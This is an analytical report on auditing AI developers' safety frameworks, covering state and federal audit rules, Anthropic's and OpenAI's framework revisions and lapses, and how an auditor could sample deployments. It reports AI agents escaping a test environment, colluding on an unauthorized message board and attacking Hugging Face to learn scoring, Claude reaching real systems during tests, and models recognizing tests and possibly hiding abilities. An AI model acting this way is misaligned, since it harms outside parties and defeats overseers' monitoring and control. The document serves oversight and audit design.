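| Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance | January 2027 |

The auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December, hold its board meeting in January and have kept every promise that has a deadline before the auditor had checked anything. The board would then be reviewing compliance based on what the company's own staff told it.

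Another difficulty is that the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so some may start work with no finished standard to audit against. An auditor might try to help by suggesting what the standards should be, but would later be assessing controls they had helped to design. The IACS rules forbid this conflict in shipping.

Still, the accord's first audits come about a year before those in Illinois, and it applies to six companies at once. If the companies publish the results, outsiders can compare them before the Illinois audits begin. But the four layers do not include publication, and the external auditor reports to the board committee, so outsiders may learn only that a company hired an auditor.

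The federal government also reviews advanced models, with the developers' consent. In June, Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for these reviews by 1 August, and they met the deadline. When they were about to brief companies on the framework, the White House would not say whether it would release the document (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 9 September, a coalition asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some details of weapons-risk testing should stay secret, but outsiders can't tell how much a favourable review means unless they know at least what the reviews cover.

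### Who may call themselves an auditor

While Illinois legislators were debating SB 315, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing in it would prevent "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Amendments the following week clarified who could be an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety.

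The final law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. But auditors need no licence, and the developer is the first to decide whether a candidate is competent enough.

In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that deal with auditors but do not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Only registered auditors may offer or carry out AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

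The other bill, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI models and systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency must gather advice on standards and certify the first organizations by January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. A developer could then hire a certified Californian organization for its Illinois audit, but Illinois does not require it to.

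An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write the standards and develop procedures for suspending auditors or striking them off, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing independent AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill to follow early in 2027. The Coalition advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, so it is judging laws that it helped to promote. It compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which put their reputations at stake, and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those books despite having a great reputation to lose, so the example is almost as good evidence that reputation doesn't keep auditors honest.

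Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for stricter rules under the White House accord. The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules of this kind would bring it business and might keep out competitors.

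Despite her interest, she is clearly right that a firm should not assess controls it helped to design, and that readers need to know what an assessment left out. The case for accreditation is weaker. Recognized organizations that follow the same IACS rules still differ widely in how often they report a non-conformity, and Gujarat's auditors were also certified. A licence can keep out unqualified people such as Curran's neighbour. But it does little to make a qualified auditor report bad news about a client unless the licensing body also tests the auditor's work and is willing to revoke the licence.

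Licensing too early could also do harm. Few people know how to assess these models, and nobody has settled on the best methods. An accounting firm with a large compliance department might find it easier to get a licence than a small research group that is better at finding dangerous behaviour. Desai herself writes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks.

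The shortage of experts also makes it hard for auditors to be independent. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an auditor who may want a job next year at the company they audit has a conflict of interest even if they own none of its shares. Illinois bans financial interests between the developer and the audit firm, but it only requires the report to disclose individual auditors' conflicts.

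Congress may settle the dispute for the whole country. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* includes provisions on independent verification. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under that bill, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic has an interest in evaluators not needing licences, because it would choose among them, but the lack of a licence requirement would also let small groups such as METR continue their work.

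Anthropic's draft would override some state laws as well. The company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The wording could greatly affect audits. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law requires audits at least roughly as strict. If Congress overrode the whole Illinois law, that condition would no longer apply, and developers might never have to carry out the audits due in 2028.

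## Whether AI developers have followed their frameworks

Outside auditors have had little chance to test AI developers' safety frameworks, because the deadlines in Illinois and under the White House accord have not yet arrived. The record therefore consists mostly of what developers have admitted and what critics have alleged, plus a few findings by outsiders who saw some of the evidence.

A company's admission is good evidence that something went wrong, because companies have little reason to invent failures, but the company may have left out worse ones. An allegation is most useful when anyone can check it against public documents. Nearly all the cases concern Anthropic and OpenAI. Few involve Google DeepMind, but that is weak evidence of good practice, just as an empty incident file is weak evidence that a ship is run safely.

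### Promises that changed

Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since September 2023, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Five of those revisions came between February and July 2026. Some tightened the policy. In April, for example, the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But the rewrite of February 2026 weakened several important promises, as GovAI describes:

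| Commitment | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead |
| Protecting models from theft | More capable models would need security that could stop state-level attackers | Anthropic keeps its existing protections and recommends the stronger standard to the whole industry |
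| Automated research | Once a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | The threshold is much higher, and Anthropic recommends such a case to the industry without promising one itself |

Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. As a practical reason, it also cited the research institute RAND, which considers the highest level of security "currently not possible" and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for that choice, because critics can see an open retreat more easily than a vague definition.

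GovAI's researchers point out that Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic had let people believe that the promise was binding, and some of them now distrust its new promises. The researchers still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company would not follow.

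Their argument works well for the promise to pause, which could have made Anthropic lose its position in the market, but less well for the promise about automated research. Writing a case that the risks are acceptable takes staff time, but a rival's carelessness doesn't make it harder. GovAI likewise thinks Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys especially capable models.

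GovAI also argued that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limit how fast companies may use AI to build better AI.

In a smaller change on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a foreign state. Previously the standard had left out only the most sophisticated insiders recruited by a state. The company put the standard into effect that month. It argued that the main danger from chemical and biological weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from someone getting round the filters than from theft by an employee. That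 is a reasonable argument, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have narrowed the standard if it had not been about to apply it.

The other two companies also attach conditions to their promises. OpenAI said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Each condition is sensible on its own, but if every company waits for the others, reviewers could find them all in compliance even though none has added the safeguards.

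### A threshold the models were approaching

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has corrected its framework or loosened it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer contained the entry-level threshold.

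Anthropic revised the replacement threshold in April and again on 8 July. Under the July text, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up progress but something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it by as much. It argues that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that progress may continue at the same pace if the two effects keep cancelling out.

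This revision took effect a week before the cutoff date for the Anthropic models covered in the August Risk Report, and METR later thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, which it would have had little reason to do if it had revised the text only to avoid meeting it.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he takes safety frameworks seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if the threshold had been crossed if a model technically falls short but is obviously dangerous. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases. But he objects that people rushing to release a model will find reasons why a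 rule should not apply, so he thinks a company should need much stronger grounds to change a rule while a decision under it is pending.

That describes a company with good judgement and weak rules. Outsiders can accept this while the judgement stays good, but they can't verify the judgement by comparing the company's conduct with the text of its framework.

### Missing risk assessments at OpenAI

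In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in this framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier would determine which precautions the company took.

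OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of their system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) included a tier. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times this year.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its work on the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older policy, and had given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks.

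The tiers are missing from the system cards, as anyone can check, and OpenAI did not dispute this in its statements to Forlini. The claim that their absence breaks the law is still unproven. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, in which case the dispute would be over whether it had promised to publish them.

For cyberattacks, the missing tier may be little more than a formal lapse, since OpenAI assessed the risk under another name. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so OpenAI cannot point to an equivalent for that risk. Similarly, a ship whose officers recorded the air measurement on the wrong form is in a much better position than one with no measurement on file.

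The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the model, which was the first the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk.

### How Anthropic corrected its early shortfalls

The four shortfalls that Anthropic admitted in October 2024 are minor, but its responses to them resemble the way shipping companies close an audit finding:

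| Shortfall | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of evaluations three days late | It extended the interval from three months to six |
| Staff replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy | It rewrote the ambiguous passage |
| Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts and taking the best | It began to track these gaps |
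| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for | It rewrote the policy to acknowledge that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably |

In three of the four cases, the response included a change to the framework's text. Each change may have been right, since Anthropic believed the new test tasks were better than the old ones, and a rule shouldn't require an impossible measurement. But Anthropic concluded that it needed both more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance, and if a company keeps making its policies more flexible, reviewers will have less and less to check.

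### Filters that did not run

Anthropic has made a more serious admission about the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any of the traffic from contractors who rated and tested the models' answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) takes these details from the August Risk Report.

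A software setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

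Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to obtain dangerous answers, and 62 came from neither. There is therefore little sign that anyone used the gap to build a weapon, although this depends on how well the model recognized dangerous requests.

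Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could deploy a model above the relevant threshold only with the required safeguards in place. Since October 2024, the policy had allowed lighter safeguards for Anthropic's own staff and for sufficiently trusted users, provided that Anthropic controlled access and monitored what they did. Vetting was weak and there was no logging, so the contractor traffic seems to have met neither condition and therefore to have breached the framework.

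This is the clearest case of practice differing from its description. Anthropic had tested the filters, and a reviewer who read the policy and then tried the public product would have found them working. The filters were still off for the contractors when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026.

The people who signed false rest-hour forms in shipping knew they were untrue, but nothing in this admission suggests that anyone at Anthropic knowingly signed a false statement. A promise not to punish people who report problems might help on a ship, but it would not have revealed this fault, because nobody had noticed it.

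### Tests that were not isolated

Anthropic also discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests had not been sealed off from the internet. On 30 July 2026 it described three incidents in which Claude had gone beyond the test and reached real systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the model could have got online. According to thezvi, Anthropic searched only because of events at OpenAI. He asks why anyone should trust the Risk Report's argument that the company would notice if its models misbehaved.

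The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

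Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, but they found it because they were preparing records for an outsider, much as a crew may discover a broken lifeboat engine while getting ready for an inspection.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents running on the company's experimental models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

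KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected it with its own models. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July. These facts show that both the containment and the monitoring had failed.

California went further when it sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. But it alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and did not comply with its own internal policies.

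If the state can prove this, it will have shown that a company told the public about a safeguard it did not have in practice. The Attorney General makes the allegation "on information and belief", and no court has tested it yet. It also matters whether staff ignored warning signs or missed them. If they ignored them, the monitoring system would have been working and staff would have had a reason not to act on it, but if they missed them, there might have been no effective monitoring at all.

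According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without details, since it could include trivial cases that staff stopped within seconds. The Attorney General accuses the company of refusing to provide those details and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most near misses, so many of these incidents might never have come to light without the investigation.

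Other officials had already complained. In August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it had released an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". In a September letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures and that Astra was harder to audit than earlier models. Both relied largely on what others had disclosed or reported, so they add little evidence about what happened inside the company.

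OpenAI responded that it had strengthened the isolation of its research systems, monitored its models more widely during training and evaluation, and set clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern. For Astra, it began monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test before wider use inside the company. If OpenAI introduced complete monitoring only with Astra, some of what earlier models did presumably went unmonitored. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own safeguards, and the lawsuit disputes statements of this kind.

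### When a framework changed a decision

To show that its framework matters, a company would have to point to something it did because of the framework, preferably at some cost.

Anthropic's best example is its biological weapons filters, which it says it developed to meet the safeguards its policy required for more capable models. Building them took a lot of effort, and some other companies have since added similar filters. Anthropic might have built something like them anyway to protect its reputation. But its policy had named the requirement in advance, and outsiders can test the resulting safeguard. The contractor episode shows that the safeguard was incomplete, though it doesn't show that the policy had no effect.

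Goryachev (2026) reports in a blog post that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its upgraded security requirements, moved the model into isolated testing and promised an outside evaluation. That month it also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after those two weeks.

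These steps were a large enough sacrifice to take seriously, and OpenAI says its framework requires it to slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe. But OpenAI took them a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while attorneys general were writing letters, and an embarrassed company without any framework might have done the same. Astra was also on the market about four weeks after the announcement, while it was still rated critical. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI fixed in those four weeks to judge whether the framework had protected anyone or merely delayed the release.

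Anthropic's pause in November is the largest of these decisions. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to align them better and make them harder to steal. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

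Amodei called the decision to pause proactive and said no incident had triggered it, and the framework did not clearly require it. The framework may still have contributed, because the pause came three weeks after the company disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated research, which calls for stronger security. But critics had also been attacking the company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

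Anthropic paused nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. This supports GovAI's view that the promise was never a good guide to what the company would do. It also means that outsiders trying to predict the next pause will learn more from Anthropic's leaders than from its policy.

### Longer reports

The 186-page August Risk Report informed people outside the company. Thezvi had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Without the report, outsiders might never have heard about the contractors.

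In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but there is no public sign that it trained, used or released a model differently as a result. Thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection in the report but keeps the conclusion that the objection undermined. Anthropic also disclosed a stronger model, which it calls Model 2, and said it had no plans to release it. Caution is one possible reason, but Thezvi suggests that the model might be too specialized for customers, or that Anthropic might not want to speed up its rivals.

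Dated targets may have more influence than long analyses. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters by January 2027. The method had to be at least as effective as all the outsiders in its bounty programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September.

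Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so this is a self-assessment. It is still more specific than most of what companies publish, and an auditor could repeat the comparison. But finding even an excellent way round the filters would not have revealed that they were switched off for 50,000 contractors.

### What outsiders cannot see

Loosened text is the best-documented failure, because anyone can compare Anthropic's old and new versions line by line, but it isn't necessarily the most common or the most dangerous. The contractor traffic and the tests with internet access are fewer cases but stronger evidence of paperwork compliance. Outsiders learned of them only because Anthropic looked and published what it found. At OpenAI, an outside company noticed the attack because it was the victim. A lapse that harmed nobody outside the company and that the developer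 never looked for would not appear in the record.

Outside reviewers have not yet established whether developers follow their frameworks. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their assessment as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but could not check for themselves whether the monitoring described in the report was running. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the only source for both facts is a review that the company could have blocked.

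Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, and Amodei writes that evaluators with access like that of employees have begun work at Anthropic. In the meantime, the company's own staff are best placed to notice a discrepancy. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic now guarantees this access only for a group of at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company gives good security reasons for the change, but fewer people can now compare the whole report with their daily work.

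## Designing an audit of an AI developer's practice

An outside auditor could compare a developer's reports with its daily work, but would need evidence other than what the developer prepared for the audit. Certification auditors on ships mostly saw files and equipment while the ship was docked. An auditor of an AI developer should instead first establish what the company's systems and staff did, then check whether the documents describe it.

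### Limits of the shipping comparison

Port inspectors have far too many ships to board them all, but only six companies signed the White House accord, so auditors could examine each one in depth. They could also station people permanently in the companies' offices, as the US nuclear regulator does with at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI developers and would give evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have.

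The small number of developers also has drawbacks. Nobody will be able to compare auditors across thousands of similar audits, as the IMO panel did with ROs. There are few accidents to learn from, so an auditor has to guess which weaknesses matter most. An auditor with six possible clients can hardly afford to lose one.

Digital records are the auditor's biggest advantage. On a ship, an officer's signature may be the only evidence that someone measured the air. An AI developer's computers usually record each test or release of a model as it happens, for reasons unrelated to any audit. But people choose what the computers record, and at Anthropic the setting that turned off the filters for contractors also turned off the logging. An auditor should therefore compare records that different teams keep for different purposes, such as computing bills and test results.

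Audit results go out of date sooner when the audited system changes often. A lifeboat engine that starts today will probably start next week, but a developer can change a model's filters or tools on any day. Safety frameworks change too, so a yearly audit of Anthropic would cover several versions. The auditor would have to judge each release by the version in force when it came out, and should also list every revision that made a requirement easier to meet.

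Unlike a lifeboat engine, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, in which signs that the model thought it was being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training. A model that recognizes a test might hide a dangerous ability, and an auditor who repeats the test could get the same misleading result. Ship crews also behave better when an inspector is watching, so an AI auditor has to allow for changes in behavior by both the developer's staff and the model.

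Few people can judge whether a test of a model's weapons knowledge is any good, and many of them work for the developers. Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle than in shipping, because a stolen training method is worth far more than a stolen safety manual. But some of the most useful checks don't require rare expertise or access to valuable secrets. For example, to check whether a test finished before a release, an auditor needs only the two dates and some confidence that they are accurate.

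### What the existing proposals would catch

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out three levels of compliance review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with a firm that evaluates AI models | The same, with experts in several fields |
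| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes, signed statements | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily messages, observed work, system logs and the reviewer's own tests |
| Standard | The framework's own wording | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| After a breach | No delay to any model | Delays until a few key areas comply | Delays until a wider set of key areas comply |
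| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would miss almost all paperwork compliance. It resembles auditing a shipping company's head office without boarding a ship. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that its high-level evidence may not reveal gaps in compliance, but they still consider it a reasonable option for a company's first review. That seems too generous, because the review might reassure the public even though the reviewer had little chance of finding anything wrong.

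The more ambitious review could find a gap if an employee mentioned it or if two documents disagreed. Only the comprehensive review uses system logs and direct observation, which don't depend on what people choose to tell the reviewer.

The list of controls is useful but risky. Homewood and colleagues, for example, take the aim that a safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) should stay accurate after release, and break it into five controls, including two named people to monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of threats. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls, which is much easier than judging a vague promise. But a company could have all five controls in place and still have an inaccurate safety case. Each new finding would also tempt the company to add another control, which is how shipping companies' manuals grew. The auditor should also test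 the aim directly, by picking a few statements from the safety case and checking whether they are still true.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length and access | Would it find practice that departs from documents? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, limited internal information | No | $300,000–$600,000 |
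| 2 | Months; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Yes, in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | Yes, including most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Yes, including determined deception | Several million dollars a year |

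Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. An audit meant to catch paperwork compliance should be at least level 2, because by their account a level 1 auditor cannot detect a gap between documents and practice.

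Even a level 2 auditor might not have noticed the contractors' missing filters, because an auditor at that level assumes that the areas sampled are representative. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor confirms that a company's main product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes three types of third-party assessment. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing the tests' design, or examining whether the results support the conclusion. In robustness assessments, outsiders use their own methods, including attempts to bypass the safeguards. In supplementation, outside specialists help the developer with work it lacks the people or knowledge to do.

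These assessments mainly test whether a model is safe, and the Forum's report does not cover regulatory compliance. An assessor can discover that a developer ran a test badly by repeating it, but if the developer released a model without testing it, there is no test to repeat. The Forum also notes that documents describe a system's intended design and reveal little about how it works in operation. An assessor could have found the missing filters by trying to get round the safeguards, but only from a contractor's account. Specialists can help with an audit, but they should not audit tests they designed.

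Homewood and Brundage contributed to each other's papers, so the similarities between the two proposals are not independent support. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the result. That suits an audit of practice, because a claim such as "our monitor covers all internal use" is either true of the company's systems or not. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would gain from more of this work.

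### Auditing one promise

Suppose a developer's framework promises to evaluate each model before deployment. The auditor must first define "model", which might include a version adapted for one customer, and "deployment", which might include use by the company's own staff. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI, so a promise that covered only public releases would not have applied to them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its release. The auditor should write down the definitions before looking at any records, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

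In this invented case, the company deployed models 400 times in a year, counting updates, customers' versions and internal use. Twenty of these, or 5 percent, went ahead without an evaluation. The company's official list contains only the other 380, because the company adds deployments to it during evaluation.

| Check | Would it reveal the 20 deployments? | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
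| Reading the policy | No | Vague or loosened promises |
| Checking the developer's list | No | Missing dates and signatures |
| Sampling deployments from system logs | Probably, if the sample is large enough | How common breaches are |
| Re-running an evaluation | No | Wrong or invented results |
| Interviewing staff privately | Perhaps | Why people skip the step |
| Observing an incident exercise | Perhaps, by accident | Whether staff can find and withdraw a model |

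The auditor has to draw the sample from a record of what was running, such as the logs of the computers that answer users' requests. An auditor who relies on the developer's list can miss violations even after checking all 380 entries, because the list may omit some deployments. For each deployment in the sample, the auditor finds when someone first used the model and when the evaluation finished. If the evaluation finished after the first use, or there wasn't one, the developer broke its promise to evaluate the model before deploying it.

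An auditor can also re-run an evaluation to check the reported result. If the company reported that a model failed a test of weapons knowledge and the same version now passes easily, the original result was wrong or came from another version. Models' answers vary between runs, so small differences mean little. A matching result doesn't show when the company first ran the test, and both results will mislead if the model recognizes the test.

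Private interviews can uncover deployments missing from the logs the auditor knew to request. For a 2025 review, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key Anthropic employees. Key employees can best explain how a system should work, but to learn how people use it, the auditor should also interview randomly chosen staff who release models. It helps to ask them about particular cases, such as the last model released before its test results were in.

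For the incident exercise, the auditor might announce that a particular model has failed a safety test and must come out of use, then time how long staff take to find and shut down every running copy. This is like asking a ship's crew to start the lifeboat engine, and the result is hard to dispute. The ability is worth testing because OpenAI took days longer than Hugging Face to connect the July attack with its own models. If staff find copies that were not on any list, those copies may also have been deployed without the evaluation.

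### How many deployments to check

If 5 percent of a very large set of deployments break the rule, each random check has a 95 percent chance of landing on one that complies. The chance that 20 checks find at least one breach is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent

With 59 checks, the chance rises to 95 percent:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

For a set of 400, the chances are slightly higher, because the auditor never draws the same deployment twice. The auditor should check every item in a small set, because sampling saves too little work to justify the risk of missing a breach. If a company made 12 major releases and broke the rule once, an auditor who checked six of them at random would have only an even chance of finding the breach.

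A clean sample also doesn't rule out breaches. If 59 checks find no breach, the true rate is probably below 5 percent, but it could easily be 1 percent. At that rate, 59 checks would find a breach only 45 percent of the time, and the auditor would need 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one. One untested model among 400 might be the most capable one, so the auditor should check every deployment of the most powerful models and sample the rest.

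These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every breach he or she checks. If half of the missing evaluations have convincing false records, each check has only a 2.5 percent chance of exposing a breach, and the auditor needs 119 checks instead of 59. If all of them do, no number of checks will expose a breach.

With digital logs, a simple program could compare the two dates for all 400 deployments, which no ship auditor could do with paper permits. The auditor could use the time saved to check a random sample of the dates against computing bills, staff messages and raw test output.

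Random sampling works badly when all the failures are in one place, as with Anthropic's contractors. Suppose one route into a model has no filter and carries one in every 1,000 exchanges. A random sample of 59 exchanges would have about a 6 percent chance of including any from that route. An auditor who listed every route and sent a request down each one that should trigger the filter would find the fault immediately. The list of routes matters more than the size of the sample, so it should come from network records, not from the team that runs the filters.

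An experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, supports this distinction between collecting more evidence and getting better evidence. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and its access to the model's internals. More queries and larger auditors helped more than internal access when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. But internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another.

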